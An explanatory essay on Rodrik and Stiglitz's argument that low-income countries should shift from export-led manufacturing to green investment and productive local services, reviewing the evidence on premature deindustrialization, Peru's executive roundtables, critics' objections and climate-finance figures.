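# Rodrik and Stiglitz's New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations

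## What Rodrik and Stiglitz argue and the economics behind it

*A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations* (2024) is an essay by Dani Rodrik of Harvard University and Nobel laureate Joseph E. Stiglitz of Columbia University on how poor countries can catch up with rich ones. The developing economies that grew fastest over the past seventy years, including South Korea, Taiwan and later China, moved farm workers into factories and exported the goods they made. Economists call this export-oriented industrialization. Rodrik and Stiglitz argue that this strategy no longer works for today's low-income countries. They want governments to replace it with investment in the green transition (the shift away from fossil fuels) and more productive jobs in local services.

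They wrote the essay for a joint project of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) and the International Economic Association, where Rodrik was president from 2021 to 2023. The manuscript is dated February 2024. Routledge published an edited version as chapter 7, pages 89–107, of *The New Global Economic Order* (2026), an open-access volume that Rodrik edited with Lili Yan Ing of ERIA. The argument and most of the sentences are the same in both versions, but one small change alters the meaning. In the 2024 manuscript, the importance of "good jobs" is the reason for governments to promote technology that helps workers. The printed chapter has "green jobs" instead, which fits the passage less well and looks like an editing slip.

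### Why moving workers makes a country richer

The central concept is structural transformation, the movement of workers from less productive to more productive work. Suppose a country has 100 workers. Eighty farm and produce $1,000 each a year, and twenty work in factories and produce $5,000 each, so total output is $180,000. If ten farmers take factory jobs and produce as much as the workers already there, output rises to $220,000, a gain of 22 percent, although nobody has become better at either job. In general, moving a share *s* of the workforce raises output per worker by *s* × (factory productivity − farm productivity). The gain is large when the productivity gap is wide and many people can move. A modern factory that hires almost nobody adds little in this way, however productive it is. This is why Rodrik and Stiglitz are interested in "labor-absorbing" sectors, which can employ large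 numbers of people, especially those with little schooling.

Manufacturing used to offer developing countries both productivity growth and jobs. Piero Ghezzi, a former Peruvian minister, explains why in *Mesas Ejecutivas en Perú* (2019). Factories needed many unskilled workers, which poor countries had. Their productivity also tended to rise toward the world's best level even where schools and institutions were weak, a pattern Rodrik documented in 2013. Countries that mastered simple goods could move on to harder ones. Factory goods could also be exported. When a barber or a bus company becomes more productive, the local price tends to fall, and local demand limits how far the business can grow. A small country's shirt exporters sell at a world price that they hardly affect, so they can become more productive and hire more people at the same time.

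In the conference slides *The End of the Manufacturing Export-Led Growth Model*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (2017) note that exports also brought in foreign currency to pay for imports, knowledge that firms gained by competing abroad, and tax revenue, which governments struggle to collect from small informal businesses. Any replacement for export-led growth has to provide these benefits as well as jobs.

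### From learning to services

Rodrik and Stiglitz regard learning by individuals, firms, governments and whole societies as the fundamental source of long-run growth. Education and good institutions are therefore indispensable, but they are not sufficient, because educated workers add little to growth until somebody creates modern businesses to employ them. The Indian state of Kerala, for example, invested steadily in education and health, and human development improved, but strong economic growth did not follow. Rodrik and Stiglitz think something similar happened in many Latin American and African countries that adopted the Washington Consensus, a package of market-oriented reforms. These countries improved their schooling, governance and macroeconomic stability, but the results were disappointing.

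Rodrik and Stiglitz mention Kerala in a footnote, without growth figures, and a single state is limited evidence. It does support the more modest part of their claim, that schooling alone may not be enough, but it doesn't show whether a more active industrial policy would have helped. For that, they rely on East Asia, where schooling, institutions and new industries advanced together. They read this as evidence that good fundamentals are as much a result of growth as a precondition for it. Growth can also come without structural transformation, typically from oil or minerals, but in their account it tends to disappear when the commodity boom ends.

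Rodrik and Stiglitz therefore argue that a country needs an explicit strategy for changing what it produces. Development economists now put much of their effort into randomized controlled trials, which compare people or firms randomly assigned to receive a program with others that are not. Rodrik and Stiglitz credit these trials with real gains in health and education, but object that the largest growth successes came from economy-wide reforms that nobody could have randomized. China tried new arrangements in a few provinces and then extended what seemed to work, which was a looser standard of proof but good enough to learn from.

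Factories used to provide the structural transformation that fast growth needs, but technology has made this harder. New manufacturing methods use more machinery and skill, which has raised productivity in the rich countries that invent them and eroded the advantage of cheap labor elsewhere. Global value chains, in which firms in several countries each make part of one good, reinforce the effect because the leading firms set quality standards that labor-intensive producers cannot meet. The result is premature deindustrialization, in which manufacturing's share of jobs or output begins to fall at lower incomes than it did in the countries that industrialized first.

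The other pressures are less specific to manufacturing. Rivalry between the United States and China, and a wider backlash against globalization, have made it harder to grow through trade. As consumers get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services. Climate change hurts farming in many poor countries, and the response to it reduces demand for carbon-intensive goods.

Jörg Bibow, an economist at Skidmore College, adds a reason that the essay does not stress. In *Globalization—Quo Vadis?* (2026), he points out that the rise of Japan, then of the smaller Asian exporters, then of China each provoked protectionism in the United States and Europe. He doubts that rich countries would welcome the goods if every developing country tried to grow through exports at once. On this view, export-led growth could never have worked for all of them together, regardless of changes in technology.

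After ruling out manufacturing as the main employer, Rodrik and Stiglitz settle on services largely by eliminating the alternatives. Farms shed workers as they modernize. Building solar and wind capacity creates jobs but also destroys some in fossil fuels, and Rodrik and Stiglitz doubt that it can employ the people factories would once have hired. Call centers and software firms in India and the Philippines compete globally but need skilled staff. That leaves non-tradable services, which firms sell where they produce them, such as retail, restaurants, transport, and care. Under their strategy, governments would encourage larger service firms to hire low-skilled workers, help the more dynamic small firms become more productive, and steer new technology, including AI, toward assisting low-skilled workers instead of replacing them.

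Bibow writes that "with manufacturing out, services win by default." This process of elimination is persuasive about where people will end up working, but it cannot establish that their work there will become much more productive, which the whole strategy depends on. Rodrik and Stiglitz acknowledge this when they write that policymakers have no successful models to emulate.

### What they do not claim

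Rodrik and Stiglitz judge East Asia's growth strategies to be a poor fit for low-income countries now, then add that "at the very least, they are insufficient". Their argument needs only the second, weaker claim. They expect manufacturing to remain important in most countries as a source of exports, tax revenue and demand for local suppliers, and they allow that a few smaller countries may still find a niche and grow through factory exports. But they deny that manufacturing can again employ most job seekers. They also think agriculture deserves investment, since so many poor people will continue to depend on it for their living.

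Rodrik and Stiglitz also concede that growth built on services will probably be slower than East Asia's was. But they expect it to be more inclusive, because poorer workers would gain directly through better jobs instead of waiting for prosperity to spread from exporters.

Rodrik and Stiglitz are concerned with the structure of employment, not its total amount. In a footnote, they write that sensible macroeconomic policy and flexible labor markets "will ensure full employment", which is a strong assumption, but a country can be fully employed and still poor if most people sell snacks at the roadside. Bibow does not share their confidence about full employment. In a review of Rodrik's later book and the Routledge volume, he finds it strange that Rodrik never mentions the job guarantee, a proposal associated with the economist Hyman Minsky under which the state employs anyone who wants work.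 Bibow also asks who will pay for local job programs at scale, if not the government. Funding is a question for the essay too, because Rodrik and Stiglitz describe low-income countries as practically shut out of bond markets.

### Why corrective taxes and subsidies fall short

Most economists accept that markets sometimes fail, and they have a standard remedy. The government taxes a firm's activity by the amount it harms others, or subsidizes it by the amount it benefits them. These are called Pigouvian taxes and subsidies, after the economist Arthur Pigou. A carbon tax is a familiar example. A subsidy for learning follows the same logic. The first company to discover that a region can grow export-quality blueberries pays for the trial, and its neighbors copy the result for free, so too few companies will try without help.

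The remedy requires the government to measure the gap between private and social cost, which Rodrik and Stiglitz think it usually cannot do. Officials do not know in advance which market failures are holding an industry back, how large they are, how firms will respond or how the technology will develop. Several failures tend to occur together, and some, such as a bank's refusal to lend to a sound but unfamiliar business, are not price distortions that a tax could offset. Rodrik and Stiglitz also cite Martin Weitzman's result that a direct limit on pollution can be better than a tax when officials are unsure how strongly firms will react. A tax sets the price of polluting, but officials cannot then predict how much firms will pollute. If exceeding the safe quantity would be very harmful, a limit can be the better tool even if it makes the cuts more expensive than necessary.

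Their alternative is industrial policy, government action meant to change what an economy produces and how, conducted as a process of discovery. Contributors to the Routledge volume disagree about how far it should depart from a country's present strengths. In the preceding chapter, Ing and Justin Yifu Lin advise governments to proceed gradually and build on comparative advantage, the things a country can already produce relatively cheaply. Rodrik and Stiglitz think the critical question is which advantages to acquire. They note that South Korea had no comparative advantage in computer chips in 1960.

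### Five elements of industrial policy, and Peru's roundtables

The essay breaks successful industrial policy into embeddedness, coordination, monitoring, conditionality and institutional development. Its example of organized dialogue between state and business is Peru's *mesas ejecutivas* (executive roundtables), which Ghezzi set up in late 2014 while minister of production. The first two covered forestry and fish farming.

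Embeddedness is a term from the sociologist Peter Evans. Officials need regular contact with firms, because firms know what obstructs them, and enough independence not to end up working for those firms. Peru's roundtables brought companies and agencies together every two weeks, with further meetings in between. Ghezzi wanted people who farmed fish to take part, not only lobbyists from trade associations. On a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, he recalled that labor inspectors had been demanding steel-toed boots on sea platforms, where heavy boots are dangerous, a problem that no tax or subsidy would have revealed.

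Ghezzi estimated that at least 70 percent of the coordination problems were between public bodies rather than between government and business. Fish farmers could not export much without a credible sanitary authority to certify their product, so Peru created one, and the roundtable helped it learn its job. He contrasts this with farming on land, where a law of around 2000 had halved the tax rate. Agriculture boomed, and he credits irrigation projects and an effective sanitary agency as well as the incentives. Fish farming had no such public support and did not take off. A minister of production cannot give orders to other ministries, but Ghezzi got cooperation because he was close to the finance minister, who found the money for what the roundtables agreed.

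Rodrik and Stiglitz use "monitoring" to mean that governments check results, drop what fails and adjust the rest. Ghezzi goes further and argues that officials understand a problem properly only once they try to fix it, so a long diagnosis by consultants is mostly wasted time. He cites Malaysia's delivery unit PEMANDU, where about 70 percent of initial plans were heavily revised during implementation.

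Conditionality is the element Peru illustrates least well. In East Asia, firms kept state support only while they performed well, often as measured by exports. Peru's roundtables ruled out tax exemptions from the start, which guarded against favoritism but also left officials with little support to withdraw. In the summary that Rodrik and Stiglitz quote, the roundtables instead divided responsibility, with the government handling "my problems", such as red tape, and firms handling "your problems", such as investment in quality. Ghezzi told the podcast that this distinction was more for outside audiences and that participants would not much recognize it.

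Finally, institutional development means that a state builds its capacity through practice. Rodrik and Stiglitz stress that East Asian governments had little experience of industrial policy when they started. The roundtables continued after Ghezzi's term ended in 2016, and Chile has since adopted the method. Local and regional governments, where many of the problems arise, remain much weaker.

Nearly all of this comes from the man who designed the scheme, and he writes that his 2019 guidelines describe how a roundtable should work, not necessarily how Peru's do. The guidelines explain the method in concrete terms but don't measure its effect on jobs or productivity. The choice of sectors also matters, because timber and fish exporters are few enough to send representatives to a roundtable, while the street vendors and hairdressers whose productivity the new strategy needs to raise are too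 numerous.

### The idea before and after the essay

Stiglitz had been arguing for some years against relying on factories. He and Bruce Greenwald presented their slides in Mexico City in June 2017, and that October he urged African countries to coordinate policy across agriculture, manufacturing, mining and services, according to tralac's *Stiglitz delivers inaugural Ndiaye Lecture, urges coordinated strategy for Africa’s economic success* (2017). He then published *From manufacturing-led export growth to a twenty-first-century inclusive growth strategy* (2018) as a working paper. In these earlier versions, each sector had its own task; mining and oil, for instance, would bring in foreign exchange. The 2024 essay is vaguer about which sectors will earn it. In 2018 Stiglitz thought a well-coordinated strategy could match the success of the old model, but by 2024 he and Rodrik no longer expected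 to come close to East Asia's growth rates.

Rodrik took up the argument again in a book, *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), which addresses poverty in developing countries together with climate change and the decline of the middle class in rich ones. He calls his approach to all three problems "productivism". Bibow describes it as essentially a new name for industrial policy, with the focus on services, and finds "clear echoes" of the book in the two chapters Rodrik wrote with Stiglitz for the Routledge volume.

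Reviewers have mostly welcomed the book but doubted how much its proposals can achieve. In *A New Progressive Paradigm* (2025), a review in the IMF's magazine, Christoph Rosenberg finds the book largely silent on migration, debt and the rapid advance of AI, and questions whether detailed local programs can cure a widespread political malaise. His criticism about debt and AI applies less to the essay, which briefly discusses both. In Foreign Policy In Focus' *Dani Rodrik on the Post-Neoliberal World*, Walden Bello praises the account of China's development but thinks Rodrik underestimates how disruptive the United States has become. He argues that developing countries should work with whatever partners they can find and protect themselves from Washington, instead of waiting for a reformed globalization that he believes Washington is determined to wreck.

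## Can factories still employ enough people? Evidence from countries and firms

For many years Rodrik was a prominent advocate of the factory-led growth that he now thinks most poor countries cannot repeat. In 2011 he published a column called "The Manufacturing Imperative". Writing for Social Europe in 2026, he recalls that an African policymaker at a Harvard conference praised the column but noted that it contradicted what he was now saying. Rodrik agrees that it does, and says he still finds broad industrialization as desirable as ever but no longer thinks it feasible.

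### How new machines abroad can cost jobs in poor countries

*Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (Diao, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), which Rodrik co-wrote, sets out the mechanism in a simple model. A factory in a low-income country can make its product with many workers or with a lot of machinery. Suppose a shirt sells for $10 and costs $9.00 to make by the first method and $9.50 by the second. Wages are low, so the factory hires workers. Then firms in rich countries improve the machinery, their costs fall, and competition pushes the world price down to $8. The factory can buy the same machines, but capital, skilled staff and reliable infrastructure are scarce where it operates, so its costs fall by less than the price, to $7.80 a shirt. The old method now loses money, so the factory has to mechanize to survive, and its margin shrinks from $1 to 20 cents a shirt.

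Shirt production will also fall, and each shirt will require fewer workers. Expansion becomes harder too. A labor-intensive factory can recruit from the countryside without raising wages much, but a mechanized one soon runs short of technicians and capital, so even a surge in orders creates few jobs.

Quality standards in global value chains add to the pressure. Rodrik and Stiglitz conclude that competitive factories in poor countries have become "enclaves" that employ a small part of the workforce. Workshops that serve sheltered local markets can keep their old techniques. If the theory is right, productivity should rise mainly in large factories and employment mainly in small ones.

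### Earlier and lower peaks

As countries get richer, manufacturing's share of jobs tends to rise and then fall. In *Premature deindustrialization*, Rodrik (2016) examined whether the fall now comes sooner. He used data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s and estimated how manufacturing's share varied with income and population, allowing each country its own baseline. After these adjustments, the average country's share of jobs in manufacturing was 11.7 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s.

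He then let the relationship between income and manufacturing differ before and after 1990, and calculated where each curve peaked for a typical country:

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of jobs | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that peak | $11,048 | $4,273 |
| Peak share of output | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that peak | $47,099 | $20,537 |

*Incomes are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.*

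Factory employment peaks only slightly lower than it did before 1990, but it does so at about 40 percent of the earlier income. The difference in income is statistically clear. The output estimates are much less precise, and their margins of error overlap. Rodrik chose 1990 as the dividing line because globalization sped up around then, though he calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

Low-skilled workers lost the most factory work. In a separate set of 40 countries, mainly European, manufacturing's share of low-skilled employment fell by 4 percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of high-skilled employment rose slightly. After adjusting for income and population, Latin America lost the most manufacturing jobs, and Asia on average lost none. The result for sub-Saharan Africa depended on whether the sample included Mauritius, a successful exporter of factory goods.

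### Did Rodrik first blame trade?

The 2016 study put more of the blame for poor countries' losses on trade than on technology. In a large economy that trades little, faster productivity growth in factories tends to reduce factory jobs, because goods get cheaper but people do not buy enough extra to keep everyone employed. In a small country that sells at world prices, the same progress should create factory jobs. In Rodrik's model for such a country, the change in manufacturing's share of jobs has the same sign as

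*p* + *m* − *n*

where *p* is the percentage change in the world price of manufactures relative to other goods, *m* is productivity growth in the country's factories and *n* is productivity growth in the rest of its economy. If factories improve by 4 percent, everything else improves by 1 percent and the world price falls by 5 percent, the sum is −2. Factory employment shrinks even though the factories are improving faster than the rest of the economy. Rodrik argued that many developing countries "imported" deindustrialization in this way when they opened to trade.

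The economics blogger Noah Smith noticed the difference in a February 2024 essay, republished as Dhaka Tribune's *Do poor countries need a new development strategy?* (2024). He thinks Rodrik and Stiglitz have "completely discarded" the earlier argument, since they now name technology as the main cause in poor countries too. The emphasis has moved, but Smith overstates the break. In the 2016 model, technological progress elsewhere could already lower world prices, and Rodrik's abstract named both globalization and labor-saving technology as causes. Rodrik and Stiglitz now add that poor countries must adopt the labor-saving methods themselves to stay competitive. A country that raised its factories' productivity fast enough would gain factory jobs in the 2016 model, but in the newer one, raising productivity means buying machines that need few workers.

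### Factories in Tanzania and Ethiopia

Diao and colleagues looked for this pattern in government surveys of manufacturers with at least ten workers. They followed about 3,500 firms in Tanzania from 2008 to 2016 and more than 9,000 in Ethiopia from 1996 to 2017, and estimated how fast employment and output per worker grew within each firm.

Tanzania matches the theory closely. In firms with 50 or more workers, output per worker grew by about 8 percent a year, but employment hardly changed. Smaller firms showed no clear productivity growth, but their total employment rose by 8.6 percent a year, mostly because new firms kept opening.

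The Ethiopian results are less clear. Productivity rose at similar rates in large and small firms. Total employment in large firms grew by 3.5 percent a year, enough to double it in about 20 years, while employment in small firms grew by 6.3 percent. The sharp division appears only among mechanized workshops with fewer than ten workers, where jobs grew by around 17 percent a year and productivity by roughly zero, though both estimates are imprecise. The surveys also missed many firms in Ethiopia's new industrial parks. Adding their jobs hardly changed the results, but the two later parks opened only in 2016 and 2017, so the study could not show their eventual effect.

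The researchers compared these factories with factories in the Czech Republic, a country around twenty times richer, to see whether their methods were unusually capital-intensive. Manufacturers in Ethiopia had about 20 percent as much capital per worker as Czech ones, and those in Tanzania had 43 percent. These are high figures for economies with so little capital overall. The most capital-intensive tenth of large firms reached 81 percent of the Czech average in Ethiopia and 242 percent in Tanzania. Exporters were no more labor-intensive than other manufacturers, although one would expect them to take advantage of cheap labor.

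Other explanations fit less well. Wages were only 11 to 13 percent of manufacturing value added in the two countries, compared with almost 40 percent in the Czech Republic, so expensive labor is an unlikely obstacle. New firms entered at least as often as in Vietnam, which is evidence against a generally hostile business climate. The researchers also did not find a shortage of medium-sized firms that might suggest a barrier to growth, such as a lack of credit.

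The direct link between machinery and jobs is weaker than the article suggests. When capital per worker in an industry rises by 1 percent, employment in large firms falls by about 0.07 percent in Ethiopia and 0.06 percent in Tanzania. The article's text gives these falls as 7 and 6 percent because it misreads estimates that are in logarithms. The fall is larger in Vietnam, at about 0.3 percent, yet Vietnam's formal factories took on huge numbers of workers. Demand for their products must have outweighed the effect of the machines.

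What a country makes also affects how many workers its factories need. Vietnam has a much larger share of its textile and clothing workers in sewing, which is labor-intensive, while Ethiopia and Tanzania have more of theirs in spinning and weaving, which are not. Some of the African factories' capital intensity may therefore reflect the products they make, and a government could try to change that mix of products.

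### Has Africa deindustrialized at all?

Nguimkeu and Zeufack (2019), in *Manufacturing in Structural Change in Africa*, dispute that sub-Saharan Africa has generally deindustrialized. Their working paper found that only southern Africa had done so, and not prematurely. The 2024 version, published under the same title in the journal World Development, covers 45 countries and also finds no general pattern of premature deindustrialization. Rodrik's sample had only 11 sub-Saharan countries, and his result for them changed when one was removed, so the broader study is the better guide to the region as a whole.

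The employment evidence does not settle whether the jobs are any good. When Diao and colleagues separated formal manufacturers from small and informal ones in Tanzania and Ethiopia, they found that employment had grown mainly in the small and informal ones. They cite similar results for other low-income African countries. They also found that output per worker in 16 African countries grew by an average of 2.55 percent a year between 2001 and 2018. Workers moving between sectors accounted for 1.86 points of that growth, and almost none came from rising productivity within manufacturing and the main urban services. They interpret this to mean that public spending, money from abroad and higher farm incomes raised demand in the cities, and that less productive businesses sprang up to meet it. If so, growth in output per worker will fade once the movement out of farming slows.

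"Premature deindustrialization" is probably the wrong name for the problem in much of Africa. Manufacturing jobs have increased there, but mostly in businesses too small and unproductive to do what factories did for Taiwan.

### Smith's objections and the Asian exceptions

Smith's main objection is that industrialization is still happening. Bangladesh has tripled its income per person since 1995 while moving workers into manufacturing, and Vietnam is following a similar path. South and Southeast Asia have 2.4 billion people, and Smith thinks it would be a disservice to tell them to give up on factories just as they have a chance to industrialize. He also expects Asia's competitive pressure on Africa to ease as Asian countries get richer, because their wages will rise and they will buy more from cheaper places.

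Smith finds Rodrik's own figures fairly reassuring. If manufacturing can still employ 19 percent of workers instead of 22, and its share of output keeps rising until a country is richer than Argentina, he would call that a win. But Rodrik and Stiglitz are worried about manufacturing's share of jobs, which peaks at about a fifth of the income at which its share of output does. Smith also writes that the earlier study exempted South Asia. The study did find that Asia as a whole had escaped the trend, but it listed India among the countries where factory employment peaked at a very low income.

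Rodrik and Stiglitz discuss Bangladesh and Vietnam in a note. They consider Bangladesh more an apparent exception than a real one, because it has struggled to branch out from ready-made garments and more than 90 percent of employment in textiles and garments is informal. They accept Vietnam as a success, with a particularly sharp rise in factory jobs after the mid-2010s. They credit its location next to China, which helped it win business when Chinese wages rose and again when the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods. Even in Vietnam, foreign investors such as Samsung complain of a shortage of skilled workers.

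The reply on Bangladesh is only partly convincing. Informal work can be insecure and still pay better than farming, and tripling incomes is a substantial achievement even without a second export industry. Vietnam gained from the same process that Smith expects to help other countries, in which production leaves a country as its wages rise. Vietnam's location explains why it benefited early, but does not rule out other countries doing the same later.

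Smith also asks why automation should hold back poor countries more now than it did in the 1980s. The firm data give a partial answer. In Tanzania, large factories that appeared in the survey from 2010 onward had about three-quarters more capital per worker than older ones. In Vietnam, according to Diao and colleagues, large foreign garment makers that arrived after 2014 had four to five times as much capital per worker as earlier arrivals. These figures are good evidence that new factories need fewer workers for a given investment, although they offer little evidence about the 1980s.

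Smith's last objection to the manufacturing argument is that it confuses jobs with growth. In the United States during the 1990s, manufacturing's share of output rose slightly while its share of employment fell. Smith imagines highly automated factories in India whose owners and engineers spend their earnings locally, which would create jobs in shops and restaurants. He admits that the result could be very unequal, and that a whole population cannot learn modern working habits in factories that employ few people.

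Rodrik and Stiglitz agree that factories can support other businesses. But the growth they describe depends on large numbers of people moving into more productive work, and a new job in a roadside café may be no more productive than the old one on a farm. Rodrik's best example is Mexico. He reports in Social Europe that its manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, yet productivity has been declining. Mexico had a giant market next door and governments determined to trade, so its record is strong evidence against the idea that prosperity spreads automatically from export factories. It doesn't prove that the factories were at fault, because a country's productivity can decline for many other reasons.

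In the same column, Rodrik writes that factory employment and productivity now move in opposite directions in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, India "and even Vietnam". He gives no figures, and the claim goes further than his own study with Diao. In that study, productivity in Ethiopian manufacturing as a whole rose slightly while employment grew, and Vietnam was the contrasting case, where formal factories hired workers on a large scale.

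These exceptions make the thesis hard to refute. Rodrik and Stiglitz allow that "a few smaller countries" may still succeed with factory exports, but Vietnam has about 100 million people. If every success can be dismissed as small, well located or not quite genuine, no country could count as evidence against them. A fairer test would be whether any large, poor country outside East Asia's supply chains can, over a decade or so, raise both the share of its workers in formal factories and the productivity of those factories. Tanzania had not done so by 2016. Bangladesh might come closest, but its overall growth figures are not enough to show whether it meets this test.

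### Could poor countries gain 50 million export jobs?

The economists Amirapu and Subramanian (2025), writing in the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune, accept that the old strategy has become less effective but think it may still be the best available. World exports of low- and mid-skill manufactures were worth about $5.3 trillion in 2023, and roughly two-thirds came from Brazil, China, South Korea, Taiwan and Mexico. Over the next decade, they expect rising wages and hostility toward China to push these countries into more advanced products or away from exporting. If low-income countries captured half of the markets left behind, plus a share of China's growing domestic demand, they could more than double their exports, to between $2 trillion and $2.5 trillion. The economists estimate that this would create 50 to 60 million jobs, even assuming that export factories need only half as many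 workers as they once would have.

That implies a gain of a little over $1 trillion in exports, or about one job for every $20,000 of exports. Even if poor countries won $500 billion of new sales in China, the five present exporters would have to give up more than $1 trillion of exports, around a third of what they sell now, for the figures to add up.

No retreat on that scale had happened by 2023, when the five still held two-thirds of the market. Some production has left China, but Vietnam has gained the most from this, and in 2026 Rodrik still described Chinese competition as a problem for poor countries' manufacturers in their home markets. Amirapu and Subramanian treat the retreat as a condition, and suggest that poor countries "nudge" middle-income ones to make room.

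Rodrik and Stiglitz cite a World Bank projection that sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population, now about 630 million, will grow by 740 million by 2050. This figure is not directly comparable with the number of new export jobs. The jobs would arrive over about a decade and be spread across low-income countries, including those in South Asia, while the population figure covers one region over more than 25 years and includes people who will not look for work. Spread evenly, the African increase is a little over 270 million per decade. If the export jobs did appear and Africa won all of them, they would employ about a fifth of that number.

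The estimate leaves out the work that export factories would create for suppliers and local shops. Fifty million better jobs would also be worth having, since China's manufacturing workforce, which helped transform a country of 1.4 billion people, is only about 150 million. But Rodrik estimates that 1.5 billion workers in developing countries are in jobs that neither require a university education nor face international competition. Even if exports created all 50 million jobs and every one went to these workers, more than 95 percent of them would still be farming, selling or serving for local customers.

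## How much growth green investment and local services could bring

Rodrik and Stiglitz estimate that green investment could raise developing countries' growth by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points a year. They give no figure for local services, the other half of their strategy.

### The green calculation

The estimate rests on the incremental capital-output ratio, the units of extra investment needed to raise yearly output by one unit. Rodrik and Stiglitz assume a ratio of 4. Take a country with an output of $100 billion that starts investing an extra $4 billion a year. Each year's investment adds $1 billion to yearly output, so the economy grows about one percentage point faster while the program lasts. An extra $2 billion a year would add half a point. In general:

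extra growth = extra investment (% of GDP) × share that adds new capacity ÷ capital-output ratio

Rodrik and Stiglitz set the middle term at 100 percent, but concede in a note that some of the investment may replace dirty equipment. A country that replaces a coal plant with a solar farm of the same size gets cleaner electricity but not more electricity. If half the investment goes on replacements, the gain halves. Rodrik and Stiglitz also observe that many green technologies need more capital than the ones they replace, so the ratio could be higher than 4.

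| | Extra investment of 2% of GDP | Extra investment of 4% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it adds capacity, ratio of 4 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Half replaces old equipment, ratio of 4 | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| Half replaces old equipment, ratio of 6 | 0.17 points | 0.33 points |

Some climate spending does not aim to raise output. *Delivering an integrated climate finance agenda* (Bhattacharya, Songwe and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developing countries other than China will need $3.2 trillion a year by 2035, including about $2 trillion for clean energy, $400 billion for adaptation, such as flood defenses, and $350 billion for "loss and damage", the cost of climate harm that countries fail to prevent. Rebuilding a bridge after a cyclone only restores what the country had before. Adaptation can still be an excellent use of money, and the paper puts its benefits at ten dollars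 or more for each dollar spent, but much of that benefit comes from preventing losses.

The calculation also leaves out what Rodrik and Stiglitz call a "demand-side bonus", the possible gain from building work that can draw people out of less productive jobs. In the imaginary economy of 100 workers described earlier, one more farmer moving to a job that produces $5,000 instead of $1,000 would raise total output by about 2 percent, more than the investment itself adds in a year. However, a construction job may disappear once the solar farm is running.

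Faster growth would be temporary. After ten years of growing one percentage point faster, a country would be about 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. When the extra investment stopped, the country could keep its higher income by maintaining the equipment, but growth would return to its old rate. The investment also has to add to what the country would otherwise invest. If a government pays for wind turbines by canceling roads, the growth lost from the roads offsets the growth gained from the turbines. Money from abroad makes that trade-off easier to avoid, so the growth estimate depends heavily on outside finance.

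### Whose GDP, and how much from abroad?

The investment figures behind the estimate differ between the two versions of the essay. In the 2024 draft, Rodrik and Stiglitz write that developing countries other than China need to invest an additional 2 percent of GDP a year by 2025 and 4 percent by 2030. They take these figures from a 2022 report by an expert group that Vera Songwe and Nicholas Stern co-chaired. The version that Ing and Rodrik published has "global GDP" instead of "GDP". Developing countries outside China produce about a quarter of world output, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), so 4 percent of global GDP would be about 16 percent of their own. With a ratio of 4 between investment and added output, that would add four points to growth instead of one.

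The draft is almost certainly right. *Finance for climate action* (Bhattacharya 2022), a set of slides on the expert report, gives climate-related investment in these countries as $450 billion in 2019, or 2.1 percent of their GDP, and the level needed by 2030 as $2.25 trillion, or 6.9 percent. The increase is 4.8 percentage points of their own GDP, a little more than Rodrik and Stiglitz's 4 percent, and would imply 1.2 points of extra growth.

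Both versions also contain a second inconsistency. Rodrik and Stiglitz assume that developing countries will raise half of the money at home, then conclude that they need 2 to 4 percent of GDP from abroad. But 2 to 4 percent is the entire increase in investment, so half would be 1 to 2 percent. They may have halved total climate investment instead of the increase, since half of 6.9 percent is about 3.5 percent, which is within their range. This explanation also fits *The global climate-finance challenge*, in which the report's lead economists, Songwe, Stern and Bhattacharya (2022), expected about half of all the financing to come from domestic sources and roughly $1 trillion a year from abroad. On Bhattacharya's figures, $1 trillion would be about 3 percent of these countries' GDP in 2030.

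The growth estimate therefore passes the check, but it requires $1 trillion of foreign money, which is more than the stated "half" of the $1.8 trillion increase in yearly investment.

### Climate finance in 2026

Actual flows are much smaller. Bhattacharya, Songwe and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that external climate finance was about $190 billion a year. In 2024, governments had agreed to aim for $1.3 trillion a year by 2035, nearly seven times as much.

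The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports in *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) that the climate finance rich countries provide or help to raise reached $136.7 billion in 2024, up from $132.8 billion in 2023. Private investment rose by more than this total increase, while the rest fell. Low-income countries, the main concern of Rodrik and Stiglitz's essay, received only $9.6 billion, less than in 2022.

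Much of the money also has to be paid back. Loans made up 67 percent of public climate finance in 2024, according to Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, and only about a quarter of the loans from multilateral lenders were on concessional terms. For countries that already struggle with debt, the terms matter as much as the amount. In simulations in Bhattacharya's slides, a large investment program eventually improves a country's creditworthiness because its income grows, but he considers the program feasible only at interest rates close to those of the World Bank's main lending arm. Private investors want far more. He lists their required return on a solar project as 7 percent in Germany, 17 percent in India, 22 percent in Nigeria and 38 percent in Zambia, so a solar farm that earned 15 percent a year would attract investors only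 in Germany.

Public funding is likely to fall. Most donors' multi-year pledges expired in 2025, and Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, counts new ones worth only $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Britain is the only major donor among the five countries that have made new pledges, and the United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts. The pledges cover only direct government funding, which has supplied roughly a third of climate finance, so they do not imply a 70 percent fall in the total. The UN climate talks in November 2026 ended without the pact the hosts had proposed, and many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

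A country with large savings can finance most of its green investment itself. Climate Policy Initiative found that climate finance in all developing countries passed $1 trillion in 2023 and that 80 percent of it came from domestic sources. China, however, accounted for 64 percent of the total. A low-income country with little access to bond markets currently has no lender for a green program worth 4 percent of GDP, and its government should not plan on a full extra percentage point of growth.

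### Why better shops can mean fewer shop jobs

Even a fully funded green program would probably not employ most of the people looking for work, so the strategy depends on raising productivity in local services. Rodrik and Stiglitz expect this to be slower than industrialization was, partly because service techniques are harder to copy. A sewing machine works much the same in Dhaka as in Seoul, but whether a supermarket is profitable depends on its suppliers, roads, staff and customers, which differ between cities.

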